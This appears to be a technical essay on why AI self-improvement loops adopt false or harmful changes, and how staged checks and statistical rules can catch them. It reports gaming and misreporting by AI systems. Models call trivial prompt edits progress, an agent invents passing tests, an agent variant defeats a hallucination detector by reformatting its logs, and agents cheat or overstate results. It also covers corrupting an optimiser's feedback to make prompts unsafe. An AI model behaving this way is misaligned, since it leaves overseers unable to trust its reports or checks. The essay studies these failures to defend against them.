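A loop that tests the changes one at a time will usually adopt more than one. If the incumbent's score comes from a single measurement, the first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of getting the best score so far, the third a 1 in 4 chance, and so on. For 20 useless changes, these chances add up to about 2.6, which is the average number that replace the incumbent. The loop logs each adopted change with a measured gain and the false reason given for it.

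The lucky score causes another problem if the loop stores it and never measures the incumbent again. Suppose the next proposal is sound and raises the true pass rate by five points, to 75%. Its measured score has to beat the stored 78.6% and has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the loop rejects this real improvement about four times in five. A model given the log may then generate the false claim that the idea doesn't work.

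Remeasuring the incumbent alongside each proposal removes this handicap. With fresh tasks for both, the sound change would win nearly four times in five, but a useless change would still win about half the time, so remeasuring alone doesn't keep false proposals out. Scoring both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, because only tasks on which their results differ contribute to it. If the results differ on 10 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, compared with 6.5 for separate sets of tasks. Statistical adoption rules require a margin that luck is unlikely to produce.

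### How large the effect is in real loops

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse: whoever wins a noisy contest usually looks better than they are. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for it. When a loop picks the best of K changes on tasks that influenced no earlier decision, it overstates the winner's gain on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ².

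Here s is the spread of the changes' true effects, e is the noise in each measurement, and κ is the expected value of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for four changes, 1.87 for 20). In the example above, s is zero, so the whole lead of 8.6 points is error. If s were 4.6 points, the same as e, the top-scoring change would lead the average one by about 12 points, and half of that lead would be real. The scores are therefore least reliable when the proposals hardly differ in their effects, as when a model keeps adjusting parameters that don't matter for the workload.

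To measure the effect, Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on the same small set of questions in every round, and kept the best version if it scored higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

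Most proposals made the instruction worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. The acceptance test therefore had many bad changes to reject, and it did this poorly with 16 questions, where a single answer could change the score by more than six points. By the end of those runs, the loops' own scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their held-out accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256 questions. On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same.

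The problem also affects established prompt optimisers, programs that use a model to rewrite prompts and keep the versions that score well. Hu and Tang tested two, GEPA and MIPROv2. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, when the optimisers used only 16 questions to choose between versions.

| Loop or optimiser | Task | Gain by its own score | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a good instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
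| Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a good instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, starting from a basic program | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, starting from a basic program | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, starting from a basic program | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, starting from its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, starting from its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | about 5 | −1.6 |

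These figures don't contradict GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets. They show what an operator would believe after reading only the score the optimiser uses to choose proposals. The error matters most when the starting point is already good, because little real improvement is left to find and most of the apparent gain is luck.

A larger question set makes the reported gain more accurate, but it doesn't always produce a better result. With 256 questions instead of 16, the self-rewriting loops gained more on TREC but not on GSM8K. GEPA's held-out gains did not grow with the size of the set. Each evaluation on a larger set used more of the fixed budget, so GEPA tried far fewer programs.

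There is weaker evidence that an incumbent with a lucky score blocks later improvements. After 11 to 20 rounds with 16 questions, the incumbent's score was about 13.6 points too high, which would put any new proposal at a large disadvantage. Changes that replaced such an incumbent also overstated their gains by less than the formula predicts, which is consistent with their having had to beat an inflated score. But new proposals are scored on the same questions and may share some of the incumbent's luck, which would reduce the disadvantage. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. In the one setting where they drew new questions every round, the final result was no better, although they ran it only three times.

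Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, reduces noise in its scores by testing the most promising variants on more tasks. Every variant gets 10 software-repair tasks, and those that can still edit code get another 50. A variant that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets 140 more. At a pass rate of 40%, the extra tasks lower the standard error from 6.3 points to 3.5. However, the score on all 200 tasks includes the 60 that the variant qualified on. If luck raised the score on those 60 by 10 points, the combined score would be about 3 points too high on average.

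### Harm that the metric leaves out

More measurements reduce noise, but they don't help when the metric leaves out what the model's claim is about. Checksums in the Lustre file system are an example. A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. If the sender and receiver get different numbers, the data changed on the way. The calculation takes time, and Egersdoerfer and colleagues write that Lustre's two checksum parameters, llite_checksums and osc_checksums, both significantly affect speed.

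Suppose a model wrongly claims that the machine's hardware already catches every transfer error, and so proposes turning both checksums off. The loop runs the application, which finishes sooner, and adopts the change. The measurement is correct and a hundred more runs would confirm it, but it shows only that checksums take time. The application would speed up by the same amount whether or not the hardware catches every error, so the speed-up is no evidence for the model's claim.

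In terms of probability, a result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Here the ratio is

P(faster | checksums unnecessary) / P(faster | checksums necessary) = 1.

A ratio of one means the result should not change anyone's opinion about the hardware. But the log records the false claim beside a large, repeatable gain, and a person or model reading it later can easily mistake the gain for proof of the claim.

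A loop could also check for damaged files after each run, which would catch frequent damage but probably miss rare damage. If one run in 10,000 damages a file, five test runs have a 0.05% chance of including a damaging run, and 1,000 runs have only about a 10% chance. A fixed rule works better for this kind of harm. STELLAR, the Lustre tuner, never changes on/off parameters, so it can't turn checksums off whatever the model outputs. But the rule also blocks safe changes to other on/off parameters.

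Other protective features have the same weakness. They add constant overhead but help only when something goes wrong, which seldom happens during a benchmark. PostgreSQL's fsync parameter, for example, makes the database wait until the operating system has written changes to the disk. Turning it off speeds up many workloads, but a power cut can then damage the database beyond repair. No ordinary benchmark includes a power cut, so a loop that measures only speed will tend to remove such protections one by one.

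The bias does not depend on hallucinations, since a random search would also find that the database runs faster without fsync. A language model also supplies a plausible argument that the protection is unnecessary, which makes a human reviewer less likely to object.

### A model as the judge

When the evaluator is a language model, it can be wrong about which version is better. For example, in the round that replaced two markets with seven, the evaluator rated the longer list higher although its contents had not been checked. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studies a case in which a single model proposed the changes, tested them and judged the results.

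The experiment covered six models and 54 runs. Each run started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The model drafted a new prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, wrote an evaluation, and then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared itself finished. In a third of the runs, the model's goal was to improve itself, with improvement left undefined. In another third, its goal was to make itself happier, and in the rest it had no set goal.

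The models differed widely in how often they rejected their own drafts. GPT-4o wrote 252 drafts and adopted 243, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 88 and adopted 25. A low rejection rate could mean that the drafts were good, so Stroganov did a blind audit of the runs in which the models were asked for improvement.

For the audit, Stroganov took a question that the model had used to test a change, and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. If it chose a different answer the second time, Stroganov counted the two as indistinguishable. In the table, the rejection rates cover all the runs, and the other columns show the audit results.

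| Model | Drafts rejected | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 43.8% | not audited | | | |
| Grok-4 | 18.1% | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.8% | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had adopted nearly everything it wrote, but it could not reliably tell the new answer from the old one in any of the 20 comparisons. Most of the sample came from a run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions. When GPT-4o adopted version 50, it described the change as a "remarkable evolution" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. The new prompt had the same eight sections as version 49, with labels such as "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded". Grok-4 similarly described a "genuine step forward" after adding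 the words "health literacy" to one line. Both models gave these false descriptions of their own work as reasons for adopting the changes.

GPT-5.1's changes did more damage. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the old prompt's answers won more than twice as often as the new prompt's, usually because they were shorter and more concrete. GPT-5.1 itself judged these comparisons, so it could pick the old answers. During its own runs, however, it was not blinded to which version was new, and it tested two versions of a prompt on the same question only once. The audit changed both conditions together, so it doesn't show whether the blinding or the direct comparison made the difference.

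Stroganov also searched 631 notes in which the models explained or evaluated changes while trying to improve themselves. The models never considered in these notes that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, and none repeated a test to check. A model that judges a change from a single conversation can therefore be misled by a lucky result as well as by its own mistakes.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 look better, with seven wins, but they come from only ten comparisons. Six of these compared its first prompt with no prompt, and they produced five of the wins. Of the four that tested later changes, two favoured the new prompt, one favoured the old, and one could not distinguish them. Adding a first prompt did not always help either, since across all five audited models a self-written prompt beat an empty one in 9 of 16 comparisons.

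The audit has other limits. It measured whether a model could tell its own answers apart but used no outside standard of quality. It generated only one answer per prompt and ran each combination of model and instructions only three times. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from mid-2024 and the others from the second half of 2025. Current models may judge their own changes better, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a loop can adopt almost every proposed change and describe each step as progress when the changes have no detectable effect.

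A judge's verdict staying the same when the answers swap places, and its ability to point to evidence that someone else can check, are better evidence that it is trustworthy than a high rejection rate. A high rate is not enough, because a judge that rejected drafts at random could also have one.

### Checking a judge's claims against the text

One conversation in Stroganov's study shows how simple such a check can be. Claude Opus 4.5 was testing a copy of itself and asked what the copy would change in its own prompt. The copy replied that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times and might be overemphasised. The tester pointed out that the word was not in the prompt. The copy then said it had made up the criticism and had been confident about it.

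If the tester had accepted the criticism, the next draft might have included changes to reduce an emphasis that did not exist. The new prompt could then have won a comparison for an unrelated reason, and the log would have listed the change as a successful correction even though there was no fault to correct. A quick text search would have exposed the error.

Many claims that models make when they judge changes are just as easy to check. Software can check whether a quoted sentence is in the output, whether a file exists, or whether two versions differ as the model says. An ordinary file comparison would have shown an operator that the change Grok-4 called a "genuine step forward" was a change of two words. Checks like these can filter out arguments that rest on false descriptions of the text, though they can't determine whether a market report is insightful.

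### Reports of tests that never ran

Some evaluators rely on a report of what happened instead of measuring it themselves. In one log, the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent invented six passing tests. It listed each test with the result "ok", explained what each one covered, and concluded that the test suite had verified the repair. This log would have convinced an evaluator that relied on reports. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in the main experiment because the benchmark ran its own tests on the finished code. An agent could still be misled by its own false claims while it worked, but those claims did not count towards its score.

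That protection weakened when they asked the system to reduce invented tool calls. Each variant now worked on three software-repair tasks, and the scoring program read the logs. For each task, a variant could earn up to one point if its log showed no sign of invented calls. A variant with a clean log could earn another point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

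The system had to improve its records of real tool use, which made invented calls easier to recognise, before the best legitimate variant could strip them from the output. The model could still make things up, but the false results no longer stayed in the text that later steps read.

The variant that disabled the detector replaced the special markers around real tool calls with a differently structured record and added a comment that it was using a "structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer might well have approved this as routine tidying of the logs. But the detector searched for imitations of the old markers, found none, and counted the logs as clean.

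Hiding the detector's code was not enough, because the agent could still edit the code that produced the detector's evidence. An evaluator is independent only if the loop can't change its rules or its inputs. Missing evidence also shouldn't count as a pass. Here, a rule that rejected any log without markers when the agent was known to have used tools would probably have exposed the change.

More recent models still make false reports. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, released in June 2026, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by the trade publication R&D World. These are separate problems for a loop, because cheating can produce a high score on a test that really ran, while fabrication can produce a result without any test.

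A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, though its tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR had examined the attempts and could choose how to count them, but an unattended loop whose evaluator doesn't detect cheating would use the highest figure and favour variants that cheat more.

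Agents can exaggerate their results in write-ups even when the experiments are real. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, but Epoch AI could correct the claims because it measured the gain itself. In a loop that ranks proposals by their write-ups, exaggeration would improve a proposal's chance of being accepted.

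### What corrupted feedback does to a prompt optimiser

A wrong score also affects later proposals, because the optimiser uses it to choose what to try next. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deliberately tampering with a prompt optimiser, feeding it harmful requests and corrupting its feedback, and measured how often the resulting system complied with harmful requests.

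Harmful requests alone had little effect in the standard setup, where the optimiser responded by writing a more cautious prompt. Corrupted feedback did much more damage, because the optimiser followed the false scores and wrote prompts that made the system far less safe, even though it still had instructions to make the system helpful. A second optimiser behaved similarly. A newer model started out safer but also became much less safe under corrupted feedback.

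The choice of metric mattered even when nobody tampered with the scores. The standard helpfulness score seems to have kept the prompts cautious by also rewarding safe behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a correctness score, the same harmful requests led to less safe prompts. As with Lustre's checksums, the optimiser gave up a protection that its score didn't reward.

Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used one model for nearly all of them, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their corrupted scores were also consistently biased in one direction. Hallucinated feedback may do less damage if its errors vary from round to round and partly cancel out. But a judge that makes the same error every time, such as scoring longer lists higher regardless of accuracy, would mislead the optimiser much as the corrupted scores did.

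## Verifying a change before it is adopted

A loop can check a proposed change in several ways before adopting it. The quickest checks take milliseconds, while the most demanding take weeks or need a person's attention. It makes sense to run them from least to most demanding, so that only proposals that have passed the rest reach the most demanding ones.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Cost |
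|---|---|---|---|
| Names, types and ranges against a schema | Invented parameters, illegal values | Legal values proposed for false reasons | Almost nothing |
| Dry run or static analysis | Crashes, broken code, settings the installed version rejects | Changes that run but do harm | Seconds to minutes |
| Fresh side-by-side measurement | Gains that came from an outdated or lucky score | Harm that the metric leaves out | Several benchmark runs |
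| Tasks that already worked | Regressions on known tasks | Regressions on other tasks | Several runs per task |
| Held-out tasks | Changes that suit only the tasks the loop has seen | Problems that appear only in real use | Hundreds or thousands of tasks |
| Limited deployment | Problems with real users, data and load | Rare or delayed harm | Days or weeks, and some harm to users |
| Human approval | Harm that nobody could undo | Errors that look plausible to the reviewer | A person's time |

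### What each check adds

A schema check compares a proposal with the names, types and ranges that the system accepts. PostgreSQL lists these in pg_settings. A dry run loads the change without giving it real work. MySQL 8.0, for example, can validate its settings without starting normal service, which would expose a parameter removed from that version. For code, static analysis searches the source for mistakes such as undefined variables.

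*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) presents a system that runs such checks in a fixed order. The system rewrites an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the language model. Each proposal comes with a manifest that lists the edited components, the intended effect, and the tasks expected to improve or get worse. Software checks that the manifest is complete and puts the configuration into a standard form. New code must then pass a smoke test by starting and handling made-up input without an error. The system checks for regressions only after these steps, and it stops at the first failure in the sequence. The earlier checks take less computation but can't replace the regression check, because a change that fits the required types can still alter the agent's behaviour in unexpected places.

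A comparison of the current and proposed configurations should alternate between them on the same machine. Otherwise, a cache that fills over time or a queue left behind by an earlier setting can make one look better because of when it ran.

Rerunning tasks that already worked can reveal a regression, but it can't show that an improvement will carry over to new tasks. A prompt that contains the answers to the development tasks would pass all of them. Held-out tasks would expose the problem, because the prompt would not contain their answers.

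In a limited deployment, the new version handles a small share of real requests while the current version handles the rest. Finding rare faults this way takes time. If a fault affects one request in 5,000, the new version needs to handle about 15,000 requests for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. A service with 50,000 requests a day that sends 1% of them to the new version would take a month to reach that number.

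Human approval matters most for changes whose effects a rollback can't reverse, such as deleting data, sending messages or turning off a protection against data loss. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of agents in everyday use. MOSS asks the user for approval before deployment and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. A reviewer should see the actual change and the measurements as well as the model's argument, because the argument may be false.

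### Why a checker with the same sources adds little

In many loops, a second model reviews proposals. Suppose it receives 100 false proposals, of which 60 repeat an error in an outdated manual page and 40 are the proposer's own mistakes. A reviewer that has independent information and catches 80% of errors would approve 20 of the 100. A reviewer that relies on the same manual page would probably approve all 60 that repeat its error, plus 20% of the other 40, for a total of 68. Adding more reviewers that rely on that page would not help catch those 60.

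Models can also share errors without sharing documents, because they learn from much the same text. Three leading models all got the maximum for the Lustre parameter wrong, so a vote would not have helped.

In HarnessX, one language model plans the changes, writes them and criticises them, and all these stages draw on the same store of execution records. The critic can reject a proposal, but any proposal it approves must still pass the fixed checks before it is adopted. A second checker is most useful when it has information the proposer lacked, such as the result of a query to the live system, the manual for the installed version or a new measurement.

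### Checking for regressions

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) had three language models improve their own harnesses. In each round, the system ran the current harness on two sets of tasks. It showed the model its failures on the development set, grouped by cause, and the model proposed several small changes. The system kept the other set hidden from the model and used it only to accept or reject changes. It accepted a change if the number of successful attempts rose on at least one set and fell on neither.

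The table shows the success rates on the second set, in percent, before and after the process.

| Model | Terminal-Bench-2.0 (command-line tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | AppWorld (tasks across several apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

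All nine rates rose, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Each model attempted every task twice. GLM-5 had 66 more successes in 180 attempts on AppWorld, which is far too many to be luck, but only one more in 66 attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

The acceptance test is fairly weak at filtering out changes that score well by luck. If a change has no effect, each set is about as likely to show a rise as a fall, so it passes a little over a quarter of the time. A simple comparison of scores would pass it half the time.

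Self-Harness also merges all the changes that pass in a round. In the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published, the merged version becomes the new incumbent before anyone has tested it as a whole. Two changes that work separately can interfere with each other, for example if one tells the agent to explore more before acting and the other limits its number of steps. Testing the merged version would catch this with one more evaluation.

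HarnessX applies a stricter rule and rejects any candidate that fails a task the agent had solved before. Its harnesses improved in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain over all 15 was 14.5 percentage points. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the regression check contributed.

Applied strictly, a rule against losing any previously solved task also rejects harmless changes. Suppose an agent has solved 70 tasks and would solve each of them again 98% of the time. An exact copy of the agent would pass all 70 with a probability of 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%, so the rule would reject it about three times in four. Repeated attempts at each task reduce this problem, as does limiting the total number of losses instead of banning any single one.

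### Waiting for several cases

A model given only one failure can easily hallucinate a cause for it. Some systems therefore require several related failures before making a lasting change.

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that answers questions about sports data. The system collects recurring failures and turns them into limited edits to the agent's prompts and skills (stored instructions for particular kinds of tasks). Each edit then goes through an independent review of its text and a replay in which the old and new versions handle the same requests. Before making the final selection, the system replays the surviving edits together, the step missing from Self-Harness.

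Over 30 rounds, the system's overall performance score rose by 10.8 points. In the live product, the factual correctness score was 10.5 points higher than with the original version, and average response time was 41.3% lower. The live comparison also included a newly trained database model, so these gains can't all be attributed to the edits to prompts and skills. Chen and colleagues also report a 158.1% increase in "response richness", which they measured by answer length. Longer answers may contain more useful information, but they can also contain more false statements.

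NLPG, short for natural-language policy gradients, makes the requirement for repeated evidence more explicit. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, have a model trace each failure back through the steps of an agent's work and write a correction for the step responsible. The system groups matching corrections from different runs and gives each group the score

(supporting runs / evaluated runs for that step) × failure weight × the model's confidence.

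The failure weight is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If 8 of 40 runs support a correction and the model's confidence is 0.9, the score is 0.18. With one supporting run, it would be about 0.02. The system adds the best corrections to a candidate version of its stored instructions. It then runs the candidate and the current version on the same held-out tasks, and adopts the candidate only if it meets limits on gain and regression.

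On six benchmarks, NLPG beat the strongest competing method by an average of 8.71 percentage points. On three of them, it averaged 59.0% with a small Qwen model, compared with 51.1% for the prompt optimiser GEPA. These comparisons test the whole method, not the effect of repeated evidence alone.

Counting cases works well against accidental errors, such as a misreading of one unusual run, but offers little protection against a mistake the model makes every time. If the model always attributes slow reads to a small cache, 20 slow runs will produce 20 supporting cases for the same false diagnosis. The test on held-out tasks can still catch this mistake if the false correction affects the score.

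### The theory of reliable self-evolution

These systems use sensible rules, but none comes with a proof that an adopted change is an improvement. Cai and colleagues work out what such a proof would need. They assume a fixed language model, a harness that changes, and a score between 0 and 1 for every task. J is an agent's average score over all the tasks users bring to it. A change is worth adopting if it raises J.

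They split the total gain into one part from tasks that the incumbent fails and another from tasks that it already handles. An agent's results can vary from run to run, so a task can belong partly to both groups. If the incumbent fails a task in three runs out of ten, the task counts 30% towards the failing group and 70% towards the successful one. With Z as the incumbent's failure rate, the split is

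J(candidate) − J(incumbent) = L + (1 − Z) × R.

L is Z times the average change in score on failing tasks, and R is the average change on successful tasks. Suppose Z is 0.30 and a candidate scores 0.20 higher on failing tasks but 0.02 lower on successful ones. Then L is 0.06, and the total gain is 0.06 − 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.046.

The theory doesn't rely on R directly, because gains and losses on different tasks can cancel out. It uses D, the average size of the change on successful tasks regardless of direction. In the worst case, every such change is a loss, which gives the gain bound

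J(candidate) − J(incumbent) ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

In practice, an operator has only estimates of L, D and Z, each with a possible error ε. The Two-Gate rule therefore sets a minimum τ for the estimated L and a maximum δ for the estimated D. A candidate has to meet both limits, and the guaranteed gain Δ must also be positive after allowing for the errors:

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z) × (δ + ε_D) > 0.

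Suppose that the estimated failure rate is 0.30, with an error of up to 0.02. The operator allows an average change of 0.03 on successful tasks, with an error of 0.01, and requires a gain of 0.06 from failing tasks, with an error of 0.02. The guaranteed gain is

Δ = 0.06 − 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.04 ≈ 0.011.

To qualify, the candidate must raise the average score on failing tasks by 0.20, which is equivalent to solving one in five of them. The real overall gain may be much larger than one percentage point, but the rule guarantees only about that much because it subtracts every possible error and counts the whole allowed change as a loss.

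### What the guarantee assumes

Cai and colleagues prove that the chance of adopting a candidate with a true gain below Δ is at most β, a risk level the operator chooses. The share of adopted changes with a true gain below Δ can be higher. If β is 1% and the rule adopts only 2% of all candidates, up to half of the adopted ones could fall below Δ.

The proof also depends on how the operator runs the test. The test tasks must represent what users ask for, and users must not change their requests in response to the new version. The operator can't test a change on the failures that prompted it, and must choose the candidate, the limits and the sample sizes before seeing the results. Repeated runs must be independent.

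If a language model does the scoring, its version, prompt and settings must stay the same throughout. This makes the scores comparable but not necessarily correct. A judge that always scores longer lists higher could meet this condition, and the guarantee would then apply to list length. Cai and colleagues show that if the score can differ from what users want by up to some amount, the operator has to subtract twice that amount from the guaranteed gain. In the example, a difference of 0.01 would be enough to eliminate the guaranteed gain.

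An average can also hide serious damage to a small group of tasks. A loss of 0.60 on a type of task that makes up 5% of successful tasks lowers their average by only 0.03 if the rest are unchanged. An operator who cares about a particular group, such as payment requests, needs a separate limit for that group.

### The price of a reliable answer

Small errors require large tests. Suppose an operator runs the incumbent and the candidate once on each of n tasks and averages the differences in score, which lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from the true value. To get within 0.02 with 95% confidence, the operator needs

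n = 2² × ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 18,400 tasks.

Testing both versions takes nearly 37,000 runs. Hoeffding's inequality requires this many because it uses only the range of the results and has to hold in the worst case. If most tasks have the same result under both versions, methods that take this into account need far fewer runs.

| Method | Tasks for an error of 0.02 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
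| Hoeffding's inequality | 18,400 |
| Normal approximation, largest possible variation | 9,600 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, results differ on 10% of tasks | 4,000 |
| Normal approximation, results differ on 10% of tasks | 960 |

The normal approximation assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is usually reasonable for hundreds of tasks but not strictly guaranteed. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Cai and colleagues discuss as a way to reduce evaluation, uses the measured variation and still gives a guarantee for independent tasks.

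Each of these figures applies to a single comparison. An operator who wants a total risk of 5% over 100 rounds could allow 0.05% per round, which would raise the Hoeffding figure to about 41,500 tasks per round.

The estimators in the theory itself are much more expensive. They run both versions m times on each failing task in one sample and on each successful task in another. In one illustration, Cai and colleagues use 20,000 runs per version and task, 1,000 failing tasks, and a second sample of 2,000 tasks. At a failure rate of 0.30, about 1,400 tasks in the second sample would be successful ones, so a single candidate would take

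2 × 20,000 × (1,000 + 1,400) = 96 million runs.

Even then, their formulas and risk levels give an error of about 0.08 in L, which is more than the gain of 0.06 required in the example.

The test takes many runs largely because it measures the size of changes regardless of direction, so random differences don't cancel out. If two versions each solve a task half the time and each is run three times, their measured success rates will differ by 0.31 on average. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this bias, so each task has to be run many times.

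The errors in the worked example could not occur together under these estimators either, because the error in the failure rate also affects the other two. An error of 0.02 in Z causes an error of at least 0.02/0.70, or about 0.029, in D. Using 0.029 instead of 0.01 for the error in D lowers Δ to about −0.002, so the rule rejects the candidate. The example shows how the rule works, but a real test would need a more precise estimate of the failure rate.

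An operator who only wants to know whether the average score went up can use the direct comparison, which uses far fewer resources. The Two-Gate rule also limits how much a change disrupts tasks that already worked. A practical compromise is to test the overall gain directly and set a separate limit on losses among those tasks.

### The performance ceiling

As an agent gets better, the Two-Gate rule eventually stops accepting any changes. No candidate can gain more than 1 − J, the distance to a perfect score, but the rule always subtracts the full allowance for changes on successful tasks. It can therefore approve a further change only while

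J < 1 − (1 − Z) × δ − ε,

where ε now combines the errors in the measured scores, the failure rate and the sample of successful tasks.

Suppose an agent scores 0.96 and fails 4% of its tasks. If δ is 0.03 and the combined error is 0.02, the ceiling is 1 − 0.96 × 0.03 − 0.02, or about 0.951. The agent already scores above this, so the rule would reject even a candidate that solved every task the agent fails without breaking any others.

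Cai and colleagues propose a second rule, Measured-margin, which subtracts the losses measured for each candidate instead of the full allowance. If a candidate has no measured losses, the rule subtracts only the measurement error, so it can approve improvements above the old ceiling.

Evaluation still takes more runs near a perfect score, because the remaining gains are small and hard to tell from noise. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed failure rate, the number of runs any reliable test needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − J). The number of runs in their own design grows much faster. Halving the distance to a perfect score roughly quadruples both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task, so the whole test needs about 16 times as many runs.

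### Why test data needs refreshing

The theory requires a new sample of tasks after each adoption, for two reasons. The old sample records which tasks the previous version failed, and the new version may fail different ones. The old sample was also used to choose the new version, so the new version's score on it is subject to the winner's curse.

Self-Harness uses the same second set to decide on changes in every round, so the set is not strictly held out, even though the proposing model can't see its tasks. The success rates in the table above therefore probably overstate the gains somewhat.

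Even after a rejection, an operator can reuse the sample only if the next proposal does not depend on it. If the model reads a log of earlier results and adjusts its next proposal to them, the operator needs a new sample.

Using fresh data for every adoption requires many tasks. Ten adoptions at 960 tasks each would use up 9,600, while Terminal-Bench-2.0 has only 89. A busy service can draw new tasks from its daily requests. A team with a small benchmark and without a source of new tasks can at least set some tasks aside, use them for no decisions, and score the final configuration on them once. This won't prevent a bad adoption, but it will give a fair estimate of the overall gain.

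### Do strict tests reject too much?

A strict rule that requires strong evidence will reject some good changes, and an experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that it can reject most of them. They had a GPT-5.4 mini model write 288 changes to a harness for DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. The target was a gain of at least 0.05 from failing tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on successful tasks. The strict rule accepted only two changes, based on 48 test tasks for each. In a later audit with three runs on each of 56 other tasks, 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the target.

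The number of good changes among the 95 is probably smaller. The audit was noisy too, and the target allowed so much change on successful tasks that a candidate could meet it and still lower the overall score. Cai and colleagues looked more closely at three promising candidates that the rule had rejected and could confirm only one with high confidence.

The test rejected a useful change, which raised the number of successful runs in the audit from 56 to 89 out of 168. In the original test, the change had fixed 7 of the 48 tasks, a gain of 0.146, but the cautious lower estimate of that gain was 0.038, just short of the required 0.05. It would have passed with twice as many test tasks at the same rate of success. When a strict test rejects a promising change for lack of evidence, testing that change further is better than lowering the standard for every change.

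Strict rules also reject changes that help with some tasks and harm others. HarnessX can keep such a change in a separate variant of the harness and send that variant only the tasks it handles well. On GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions for AI assistants, a single harness stopped improving, while a set of variants gained 13.6 percentage points over 15 rounds without regressing. But the operator then has several versions to maintain, and each has fewer tasks on which to check for regressions.

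Rejecting changes can also do harm when a system's surroundings keep shifting. Before Alibaba's sports system began to update itself, its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks, as users asked different questions and the databases changed. An operator in that position may reasonably accept weaker evidence for an easily reversed prompt change, while still requiring strong evidence and human approval for a change that could destroy data.

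## How an adopted error reaches later rounds

Even a strict acceptance test lets some errors through, and a loop that runs for hundreds of rounds will probably adopt a few. Later rounds can inherit such an error from the configuration, the history the model reads, rules and skills written after earlier runs, or a changed version of the proposer. Correcting the error in one of these places can leave copies in the others.

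### The configuration

Every new proposal starts from the incumbent configuration, so a false value stays there until a later change replaces it. Meanwhile, the loop keeps whichever other changes work best with that value, and removing the error can then lower the score.

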